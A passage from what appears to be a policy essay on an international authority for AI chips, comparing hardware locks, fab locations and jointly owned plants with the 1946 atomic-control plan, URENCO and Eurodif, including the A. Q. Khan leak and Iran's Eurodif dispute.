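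Limits on networking come closest to denaturing, because they exploit a difference between training a model and running it. Accelerators that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of chips answering users' questions in text needs to exchange very little data with the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the chips, but no access to the customer's code.

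To see how strong this barrier could be, suppose the outside connection carries 10 megabits a second. Writing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, takes about 3 megabits a second, so the group can serve its users normally. But training a trillion-parameter model jointly with other groups would require it to share a correction to every parameter at each step. At two bytes per parameter, one exchange would take more than 18 days, and a run of 50,000 steps would take about 2,500 years.

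Better training methods could weaken the barrier. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a small language model on eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual. At that rate, the exchanges in the example would take about five years. Compressing the data 100-fold as well would cut that to less than three weeks. It is uncertain whether both savings would work for such a large model, but the authority would have to keep adjusting the limit as methods improved. The limit also wouldn't stop anyone from running a dangerous model that had already been trained.

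In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed a more general device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A secure processor sits beside the accelerator and enforces whatever rules the parties have agreed on. It might control which other chips the accelerator can connect to, or save snapshots of its memory so that a verifier can compare them with the work the customer declared. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

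An authority could change such rules after delivery by imposing stricter ones at the next licence renewal. This would partly answer the board's question about taking back a permission that had become dangerous. A nuclear authority could not have diluted fuel further once it was inside a national reactor.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Location checks have made the most progress in practice, largely because of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Many chips pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert them. An authority that leased directly to its users would remove most of these sales.

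Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. A program on the customer's server collects data about the accelerators and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool supports three generations of chips, but only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove cryptographically that they are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The location feature can help find smuggled chips, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reported during its development that it was optional and could not disable a chip remotely.

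On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool covered just over 100,000 accelerators at the time, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*, or about half a per cent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement. It also planned physical checks after delivery but had not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

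A chip's location does not show who is using it, since a company can rent accelerators in another country over the internet. The US Commerce Department addressed this separately with restrictions on remote access that took effect on 19 November.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some kind of tracking compulsory for advanced American AI chips sent abroad. An August 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that permitted location verification. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site, so a chip might comply without any new built-in control. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal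 experience, objects that buyers could move chips before an audit they knew was coming.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the act had not yet become law.

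The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns that the bill's compulsory location checks could give attackers a new way into the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A chip authority could not give that assurance, because it would receive the data and issue the licences itself. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, though Nvidia denies that there are any. States would probably need to inspect the lock's design and share control of the key that signs the licences before they trusted a leased chip.

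### How long the barriers would hold

The table compares the two kinds of denaturing with the main controls on chips.

| Barrier | How a state could defeat it | Time needed | Would one success spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238 | Separate the isotopes again | One to three years by the 1946 estimate; months or less with existing plants | No, every kilogram needs separating |
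| Plutonium with much plutonium-240 | Accept less convenient material | Probably little extra | Yes, the same design knowledge applies to other material |
| Location check | Fake the chip's replies or stop answering | Unknown | Only if many chips share a weakness |
| Expiring licence | Get past the licence check | Unknown | Yes for a software flaw, less so for physical tampering |
| Networking limit | Remove the limit or train with less communication | Depends on training methods | Yes, a better training method works everywhere |

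Defeating a barrier requires finding a method and then applying it to each unit. A state that already knows how to run centrifuges still has to feed every kilogram of diluted uranium through them. A method for breaking a software lock may be very hard to find, but applying it to each chip can take almost no effort.

In February 2021, for example, Nvidia released a gaming card with a lock that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company had described the lock as a secure link between the card and its software, but within weeks it accidentally published a software update that removed the lock. Nvidia tried again with later cards, and in May 2022 a mining company released a program that anyone could download to restore their full mining speed.

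That lock protected the supply of cards for gamers, and an authority would spend far more on protecting AI accelerators. But it would have to protect them against governments that had the chips in their own buildings. In 2025 university researchers with physical access to servers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to defeat security features made by Intel and AMD, and reported that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI workloads. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. Nobody has published a test of such a lock against a determined government, so chips have no equivalent of the scientists' estimate of one to three years.

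An authority could try to ensure that unlocking each chip took separate physical work. If a technician needed two hours to remove the lock from one accelerator, a state with 100,000 accelerators would need 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 technicians. The state would also have to avoid destroying too many chips, and other governments would have time to respond. But if it found a software flaw that all the chips shared, it could unlock them in days. Giving each chip its own key would limit the damage from a stolen key, but would not protect against a flaw in the program that checks the keys.

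A lease adds some protection even if the locks are imperfect. It gives the authority's engineers a reason to visit regularly, and on those visits they can count the accelerators, repair them and look for signs of tampering. A lease also has an end date, and keeping accelerators past that date would itself be a danger signal. A company that sells an accelerator outright has no comparable right to ask for it back.

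Recalling the chips from a state that refused to return them would be harder. A reactor with no new fuel eventually shuts down, but an accelerator can run for years without supplies from its maker. The expiring licence would have to limit how long the state could use the chips, as fuel burn-up would have limited reactor use in the 1946 plan, and it would work only until the state broke the lock. The authority could avoid depending on the lock by keeping the accelerators in its own data centres and selling only computing time, as the Atomic Development Authority would have sold electricity from its own reactors. Governments could then cheat only by deceiving the operators or taking over the data centres.

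An authority that owned finished accelerators but no fabs could still lease them out, though it would have to be sure that the locks were genuine. If it owned the packaging plants, it could put a security processor into each package itself, as long as the firms that designed the accelerators let that processor control them. Older accelerators would remain outside the scheme unless their owners agreed to hand them over or have them modified.

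## Where the plants would stand and what happens if one is seized

A state that could not break the locks on leased accelerators might instead seize the plant that makes new ones. An international owner can choose a plant's managers, but the plant is still within reach of the host country's army. The Board of Consultants accepted this and chose where to put the Atomic Development Authority's plants with seizure in mind.

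### Balance and warning in 1946

In the chapter on the Authority's organisation, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the board pointed out that Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States. Other countries therefore had to trust American goodwill or start secret programmes. The board wanted the Authority's charter to include a plan to place similar plants and stockpiles in several countries. If one state seized the plants and stockpiles on its soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs and would not fall behind. This strategic balance would also protect them if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

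The board thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but did not expect it to stop a seizure, since it could be "little more than a token" against the host's army. Countries would get production plants for strategic rather than economic reasons, though each host could choose the site within its borders and would receive the electricity. The Authority would keep its stocks of bomb-grade material as small as it could.

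The board called a seizure an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal". It estimated that the state that seized the plant would then need "a year or more" to make enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on a war.

Baruch and his advisers raised the main objection when they met Acheson's committee and the board in May 1946, asking what would happen after the warning. Acheson's side thought that if a great power seized the plants, the only real penalty was war, which no treaty clause could guarantee. Baruch wanted penalties in the treaty anyway, and his advisers discussed giving the United Nations its own bombs to use against a violator.

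The estimate of a year was also open to doubt. The scientists who clarified the passage on denaturing that April warned that a state with a working separation plant could purify denatured material within months, and a state could get such a plant by seizing it. The balance was also politically difficult because it required the United States to help put plants like Hanford's in the Soviet Union. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain.

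### Where the fabs are

Leading-edge fabs are about as concentrated today as atomic plants were in 1946, but most of them are on an island that China claims. Taiwan made around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips in May 2024, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. TSMC's main fabs there are in Hsinchu, Tainan and Kaohsiung, all on the side of the island that faces China. The table shows the position at the end of 2025 and omits China's own fabs, which are less advanced.

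| Place | Most advanced logic production | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC, two-nanometre | TSMC plans to introduce its next processes here first |
| South Korea | Samsung, two-nanometre | Samsung is moving some new production to Texas |
| United States | Intel, two-nanometre class; TSMC, four-nanometre (both in Arizona) | Several more TSMC fabs in Arizona and a Samsung fab in Texas |
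| Japan | Older processes only | Rapidus aims for two-nanometre production in 2027 |
| Europe | Intel in Ireland, a generation or two behind | TSMC's plant in Dresden will make much older types of chip |

The new plants will reduce Taiwan's share slowly. In 2025 TSMC said that about 30 per cent of its capacity for two-nanometre and newer chips would eventually be in Arizona. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group published a forecast for a broader category, all logic chips below ten nanometres. They expected Taiwan's share of capacity to fall from 69 per cent in 2022 to 47 per cent in 2032, and the American share to rise from nothing to 28 per cent.

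These plants would protect the rest of the world against the loss of Taiwan, but they would not create the balance the board wanted, because they are all in the United States or in countries friendly to it. Suppose a chip authority had five equal fabs, in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and China. Each host would have 20 per cent of the capacity, but the Chinese government would probably see four fabs on the American side and one on its own. The board wrote of a balance "among nations" and did not say how to count allies. A balance that China accepted would probably require several leading-edge fabs in China, which American export controls have tried to prevent since 2018.

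The board was mainly concerned with a host seizing plants on its own soil, so it hardly discussed another danger that Taiwan presents. An invader that could not use the fabs might still gain from their destruction. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* suggests that China might attack to deprive the United States of the newest chips, even if it knew that capturing the fabs was futile.

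A rough calculation suggests this gain could be large. In Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026, Huawei produces 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If a war cut Nvidia's production by 90 per cent and left Huawei's unchanged, the figure would rise to 38 per cent. If only a quarter of Nvidia's production were in Taiwan and the war stopped all of it, the figure would rise to about 5 per cent. Spreading fabs among friendly countries would therefore remove much of the motive for such an attack.

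### What a captured fab needs

Anyone who seized a fab would need more than the building to run it. A Bloomberg article in the Bangkok Post reported that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable the EUV machines it had sold to TSMC. The machines also need such frequent upkeep that they would soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable.

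The evidence for a remote off switch is thin. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. According to TNW (2024), ASML could shut the machines down through the software updates they need during maintenance. An invader could try to prevent this by first cutting the fab's outside connections, but the machines would then go without updates.

Remote disabling has worked on simpler machines. In 2022, Russian soldiers stole farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, took it to Chechnya, and found that it had been locked remotely. They could still have sold it for parts. Captured lithography scanners, even if disabled, might likewise help engineers trying to build their own.

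A power cut can do as much damage as a software lock. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas. Samsung said the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers, and the fab took more than a month to return to normal, even with all its staff and suppliers available. A captured fab would have to restart without many of them. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, the specialists who maintain the EUV machines would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan after an invasion.

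However, fabs have survived losing some outside support. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running by using stockpiles and other suppliers. In October 2022, new American rules led equipment makers to withdraw their engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory manufacturer. YMTC kept producing, and a year later analysts found that a product on sale contained one of its storage chips, which was among the most advanced in the world. But YMTC did not use EUV and could still buy many parts abroad, whereas whoever seized a leading-edge fab would probably lose every foreign supplier at once.

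Some people with the necessary knowledge might also stay. TSMC's engineers do part of the routine maintenance on its EUV machines, and a captor could offer them money or threaten their families. If the host government seized the plant without a war, most employees would still live nearby. They might follow local managers instead of the foreign owner, as happened at the Chinese unit of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

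### Months from seizure to use

The board's estimate of a year can be compared with a similar estimate for a fab. Suppose a state in 1946 seized three reactors like those at Hanford, each designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat. Such a reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so the three would make about 22.5 kilograms a month. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms. Suppose also that the state already had a bomb design and a workshop, started with fresh fuel, and needed three months to cool the last fuel, extract the plutonium and shape it. Then:

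months to a given arsenal = plutonium needed ÷ monthly output + 3

Thirty bombs, more than three times the American stockpile in mid-1946, would need 180 kilograms and take 8 + 3 = 11 months, which is close to the board's figure. But two bombs, the number the United States used against Japan, would take only about three and a half months. The warning time therefore depended on how many bombs could influence a war, which the board did not specify.

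The fab in the earlier example finishes 20,000 wafers a month, and each wafer used for large accelerators yields about 19 of them. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would therefore need about 5,200 wafers. If 60 per cent of the fab's wafers were already for accelerators, it would finish that many in 13 days. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators go on sale 8 to 14 weeks after their wafers are finished, so the captor could have the cluster 10 to 16 weeks after the seizure if it also had memory, packaging plants and a data centre with enough power.

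If the captor lost only the EUV machines on the first day, it could still use some of the wafers in process. EUV prints the finest layers, which come early, so wafers in the later stages of production no longer need it. If production takes four months and half the wafers have passed their last EUV step, about 24,000 accelerator wafers could continue. At normal yields they would provide some 460,000 accelerators, and the captor could build its cluster with only 22 per cent of that number. If all the machines stopped, it would get nothing from unfinished wafers.

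| What the state seizes | Goal | Time after seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Three plutonium reactors, with bomb workshop ready | 2 bombs | About 3½ months |
| The same | 30 bombs | About 11 months |
| Fab with 60% of wafers for accelerators, still running | 100,000 accelerators | 10–16 weeks |
| Fab with 11% of wafers for accelerators, still running | 100,000 accelerators | 18–24 weeks |
| Fab with 60% for accelerators, EUV disabled, poor yield | 100,000 accelerators | 17–23 weeks |
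| Fab with all machines disabled | 100,000 accelerators | Never, from that fab |

On these assumptions, seizing a working fab would give less warning than the board expected from the seizure of an atomic plant. Training a new model might take the captor another three months, but it could use the new accelerators immediately to run models it already had.

How much 100,000 accelerators would help in a war is much less clear. A state's first atomic bombs gave it a weapon it had never had, but a state able to run a seized fab would probably already own many accelerators. By the earlier estimate, China had around 1.5 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Even if each new accelerator matched five H100s, 100,000 of them would increase that total by only a third. Keeping the fab running for years would matter far more, and the loss of parts, updates and outside engineers would do the most damage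 to that long-term production.

A chip authority could lengthen the warning time by putting fabs, memory plants and packaging plants in different countries. A host that seized a fab would have dies it could not turn into large accelerators. In 2025, for example, TSMC's Arizona fab made dies for Nvidia's accelerators that still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. But the Acheson–Lilienthal report called for each major power to have similar plants, so that the others could respond in kind if one was seized. If every host had only one stage of production, any of them could stop the world's supply.

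### The price of spreading fabs

Chipmakers have reason to keep their fabs close together. Engineers can move quickly between plants to solve problems, suppliers can keep stocks and repair teams nearby, and each process improves faster when one group works on a large volume of wafers. In 2023 TSMC found that it had too few experienced workers in Arizona to install its equipment on time, so it sent technicians from Taiwan. The fab started volume production in late 2024. In July 2025 AMD's chief executive said that chips from Arizona would cost the company 5 to 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan.

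That cost is small for accelerators. At $20,000 per wafer, a commonly reported price for TSMC's three-nanometre process, the silicon for each accelerator in the example costs about $1,050. Raising this by 20 per cent adds $210 to a product that sells for $30,000 or more. The increase would matter more to phone makers, whose products sell for less. A harder problem for the authority would be finding enough skilled people to run several leading-edge sites, since even Samsung and Intel have struggled to match TSMC's yields.

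Spreading the fabs would also spread know-how. Barnard and colleagues accepted this for atomic energy and expected the knowledge to spread widely as the plan took effect. They thought the American monopoly would end anyway, so sharing would only end it sooner. This argument is weaker for leading-edge chips. If China needs another decade to build a good EUV machine, an international fab there could train thousands of engineers to use such machines long before then, and those engineers could later staff a national fab.

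Foreign chipmakers in China have already faced this risk. Samsung has a large memory factory in Xi'an, and in 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged one of its former executives with using stolen plans to try to build a copy nearby. He denied the charge, and the copy was never finished. The authority could limit the most sensitive work to a few people, but then a host that wanted equality would have less reason to accept the plant. Adding host states would reduce what any one of them could seize, but it would also increase the number that might later build their own fabs.

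### Vulnerable data centres in Plan A

Kokotajlo and colleagues use geography differently in their scenario. They want rival states to make their computing power easy for each other to destroy, which they call mutually assured compute destruction. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them rather than lose them. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

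Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a scenario in which each side's fabs and robots would be in special zones within easy reach of the other side's weapons. The chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the rival government. A violation of Plan A is supposed to leave both sides without most of their computing power, whereas a seizure under the board's plan would have left every major power able to make bombs.

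Forethought doubts that this would work, partly because there might be so little warning. Its essay concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, and cites the scenario's estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power makes this process about five times as fast. Computing power in the scenario grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 25 days) and 14 hours in 2040 (365 ÷ 625 days). Within that time, inspectors would have to detect the violation and their government would have to act on it.

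Forethought's deeper objection is that the threat might not be credible. The fear of retaliation that stops a state from attacking in ordinary nuclear deterrence could stop a state from enforcing the deal in Plan A. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own, and the Americans might already have copied their best models elsewhere. Enforcement would do more harm as fabs, robots and data centres became a larger part of both economies. A third power would complicate enforcement further, because the United States might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres near China.

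Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable but a false alarm more dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that exposed data centres could invite a first strike or a seizure even without automation. Some nuclear weapons can survive an attack, which gives a government time to check whether a warning is real. But a government that expected to lose its data centres within hours would have a reason to act first. Friedman also objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both would have demands of their own.

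Moving data centres would be a large change, since almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that the choices companies and governments make now could become very costly to reverse.

A threat to destroy only the fabs would be a weaker deterrent, because the accelerators already in data centres would keep working. It would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that lasted two weeks, though carrying it out would prevent the violator from replacing lost chips. But a government that feared for its fabs would also have less reason to panic. It would lose future production but keep its current computing power, so it would have some time to find out whether an alarm was false.

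## URENCO and Eurodif as models for a jointly owned fab

Several groups of governments have shared ownership of uranium enrichment plants since the 1970s, though none has owned a leading-edge fab together. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up URENCO, which enriches uranium with centrifuges. France built a gaseous diffusion plant for a company called Eurodif, in which Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran also had stakes. URENCO's partners shared their technology as well as their plants, while Eurodif's foreign shareholders had a right to enriched uranium but no access to the French enrichment technology.

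### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing centrifuges. Each could have enriched uranium for its own power stations, but not at a competitive cost, so their main motive for working together was commercial, according to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by independent experts. The three governments also believed that joint management would keep the technology from spreading. An enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands.

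Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed their treaty in Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty, printed in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each country, or a company it nominates, to an equal share in the joint business. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the business and makes every decision unanimously. Without the committee's consent, nobody may export centrifuges or enriched uranium from the three countries, license the technology abroad, change who owns the business or choose the site of a major plant. The committee also settles questions about secrecy and inspections, and the business must obey its directives. But it has no part in daily operations, according to URENCO's *Governance*.

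The treaty gives the partnership a limited monopoly. None of the three governments may exploit centrifuges commercially outside it, and a government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint business, which has four months to accept. The business may not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Since 1981 any member has been free to leave with a year's notice, but none has. The rules on secrecy and peaceful use would still bind a member that left until the members agreed on new ones.

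The British and Dutch governments each own a third of URENCO, and two German electricity companies, E.ON and RWE, share the remaining third. In November 2026, *Bund will sich an Atomfirma Urenco beteiligen* (Käckenhoff and Hansen, 2026) cited German newspaper reports that the German government planned to buy the two companies' shares. E.ON, RWE and the government declined to comment. Unnamed officials cited in Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan* said Britain had asked the German government to keep URENCO under European ownership after American buyers showed interest.

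The newspapers also reported that URENCO was taking on more military work for Britain. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Urenco-Anteil kaufen* (2026), one reported that URENCO would make highly enriched uranium for British nuclear submarines. The treaty's ban covers weapons and other nuclear explosives but does not mention submarine fuel. The founders of a chip authority would also have to decide carefully which military uses of its chips to forbid.

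Leaving such a partnership can be difficult even when everyone wants to sell. By 2013 all three groups of Urenco's owners were prepared to sell. The Dutch wanted the governments to keep the power to approve shareholders, dismiss directors and veto later sales, but other owners warned that no buyer would accept these terms (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*). Three years later the German owners, E.ON and RWE, rejected a new structure that ruled out a stock market listing. Their refusal also blocked Britain's exit (Sterling and Steitz, *Urenco restructuring collapses as German owners block deal*).

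### Dividing the work

For a time URENCO resembled three national companies with a common sales office. The partners originally planned to develop one centrifuge together and pay equally for every plant. But each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They also disagreed about when to build new plants. By the mid-1970s the host country paid two-thirds of the cost of each plant, and its ownership share later rose to 90 per cent.

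URENCO became a single business only in 1993, when it concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. The IAEA's experts thought that a country that left after this could keep its existing plant running but would struggle to make new centrifuges. This division of labour discourages members from leaving, which equal shares alone do not. However, URENCO took 22 years from the treaty's entry into force to reach this point. Chipmakers introduce a new leading-edge process every two or three years, so a fab that took as long to unite its owners' technology would fall many generations behind.

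URENCO later separated centrifuge-making from enrichment. Areva, the French company that ran Eurodif, wanted centrifuges to replace its diffusion plant. Under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, URENCO and Areva became equal owners of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the centrifuges. The two owners still compete to sell enrichment, and European competition authorities forbade them to exchange commercial secrets through ETC. A committee of the four governments protects the designs, and the shareholders have no seat on it.

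This made the enrichment plants "black boxes", meaning that most of their owners have no access to the technology. In this case, even the companies that run the plants are not supposed to know how the centrifuges work. Hibbs and Rengifo found that safety regulators and the people who assemble the machines still have to learn some of the secrets.

### A black box in America

URENCO used the same approach when it built a plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010. In 1992, the three governments had signed a treaty with the United States that allowed classified information into the United States for the plant. The UK government's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012) contains a later treaty that set out detailed terms for further American plants using ETC's centrifuges. Areva planned such a plant in Idaho but never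 built it.

The later treaty permitted only peaceful uses. It limited access to classified information to people cleared by their own authorities and approved by the responsible agency. The American government could not use the information for any other purpose without the consent of the four European governments. The technology could be sent from the United States only to the European countries that had supplied it.

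Besides protecting European designs from the host, the rules controlled information going back to Europe, because American law treats data from an enrichment plant as a nuclear secret even if the machines are foreign. The Europeans would write a guide to the data they expected, based on their own plants. An American reviewer would compare the new plant's data with the guide and hold back anything the Europeans did not already know. American officials would audit a sample at least periodically.

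A fab would be harder to run as a black box. A centrifuge can spin for many years without anyone opening it, but engineers in a fab have to adjust its processes constantly to keep the yield high. The operators therefore need to know the recipes, the exact settings for each step. If an authority wanted to keep a recipe secret from most of its members, it would probably have to let the company that developed the recipe run the fab.

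That would weaken one of the main reasons for international ownership, which is to make it easier to check what is inside a chip. Enrichment offers a partial solution, because IAEA inspectors can measure the level of enrichment inside the centrifuge halls without learning the design of the machines. A chip authority could similarly give a small international team access to the masks and finished chips but not to the recipes, though the other members would have to trust that team.

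### What Khan took

The worst leak of URENCO's technology came through a Dutch contractor. In May 1972 FDO, an engineering firm that worked for URENCO's Dutch partner, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist from Pakistan. Within a week he visited the plant at Almelo without official clearance, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005). India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Late that year, his employers gave him 16 days to translate the designs of the more advanced German centrifuges into Dutch.

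*The Khan Affair* (2021), an account based on a British government file, describes how easily Khan obtained centrifuge information. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. He walked around the production area with a writing pad and asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. All three governments were supposed to approve any worker from another country, but a security officer never told the partners about Khan. Dutch officials also assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge technology, although the clearance system was designed to protect state secrets rather than to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

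FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan that December with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not received a proper summons. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

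The accounts differ on when the Dutch became suspicious. According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence was watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, while the British file records no concerns before 1975. The Dutch radio programme Argos (2005) quoted a finding that Khan had been able to collect everything FDO knew about centrifuges, and said the government had kept this from parliament since 1979.

The German partner lost its designs through a Dutch company it did not control. When partners share know-how, one careless contractor in any member country can expose it, and a fab has many more contractors than URENCO did in the 1970s. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over the theft of secrets about its two-nanometre process. One had gone to work for an equipment supplier and allegedly asked former colleagues for the information.

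A country starting from nothing would gain less from a stolen chip recipe than from a stolen centrifuge design. Pakistan could buy much of what it needed for its centrifuges from ordinary engineering firms, including 6,200 steel tubes from a Dutch manufacturer, but no ordinary firm can supply an EUV machine. A country would gain most from stealing a chip recipe if it already had advanced fabs and lacked only some of the know-how, and China is closest to that position.

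### Eurodif and Iran

Eurodif avoided this risk by sharing much less. Its plant at Tricastin in southern France opened in 1979. Only the French had access to the porous barriers central to the diffusion process. French law governed the company, and there was no treaty like the one signed at Almelo. The other shareholders provided money and were entitled to enriched uranium in proportion to their investment.

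An older report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* gives France 28 per cent of Eurodif's shares, Italy 25 per cent, and Belgium and Spain 11 per cent each. The other 25 per cent belonged to Sofidif, a French-Iranian company in which Iran held 40 per cent. Iran therefore indirectly held 10 per cent of Eurodif (0.25 × 0.40), and France held 43 per cent, including its stake through Sofidif.

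Eurodif's members were obliged to pay for the uranium they were entitled to. Italy was entitled to 23 per cent of the output when the company began, but its nuclear power programme could not use that much, so Italy tried to renegotiate. Members of a jointly owned fab could have the same problem if they committed to buying accelerators years in advance and demand then fell.

Iran's case was more serious. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had little interest in nuclear power. It cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and demanded its loan back. French companies claimed compensation for the cancelled contracts.

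The dispute lasted more than a decade. In July 1991 the two foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement when Iran, whose interest in nuclear power had revived, unexpectedly asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France replied that the old contract had expired in 1990. Under the settlement reached at the end of 1991, Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so this bought less than the original $1 billion would have in 1974.

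Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no right to the plant's uranium or technology. By 2007, France had also blocked Iran's dividends because of United Nations sanctions.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif as proof that their country needs its own enrichment plants. They leave out that Iran itself cancelled the contract, but France did refuse to supply Iran, a shareholder, when it changed its mind. This history also hurt a Russian proposal in the mid-2000s for Iran to give up enrichment at home and join a similar venture in Russia.

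Eurodif kept its technology from Iran. Iran's centrifuges were instead based on designs that Khan had taken from URENCO, in which Iran had no share. Giving shareholders rights to output protected the technology better than sharing know-how did, but it left a shareholder with nothing when its relations with the host country broke down.

The same could happen at a fab. The earlier example fab could make about 383,000 large accelerators a month if it made nothing else. A member with Iran's 10 per cent would be entitled to about 38,300 a month and could fill a data centre with 100,000 of them in less than three months. If the host then stopped deliveries, the member would keep its stake but receive no more chips. A stockpile in another country could keep the member supplied for a while, but the other members might not want it to have one.

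Eurodif's partners also had difficulty judging new technology. When the company prepared to replace diffusion with centrifuges, shareholders outside France had to rely on confidential French assessments of the risks. The IAEA's experts thought investors might find this unacceptable. Members of a jointly owned fab would face such a decision with every new manufacturing process.

### Wider schemes for nuclear fuel

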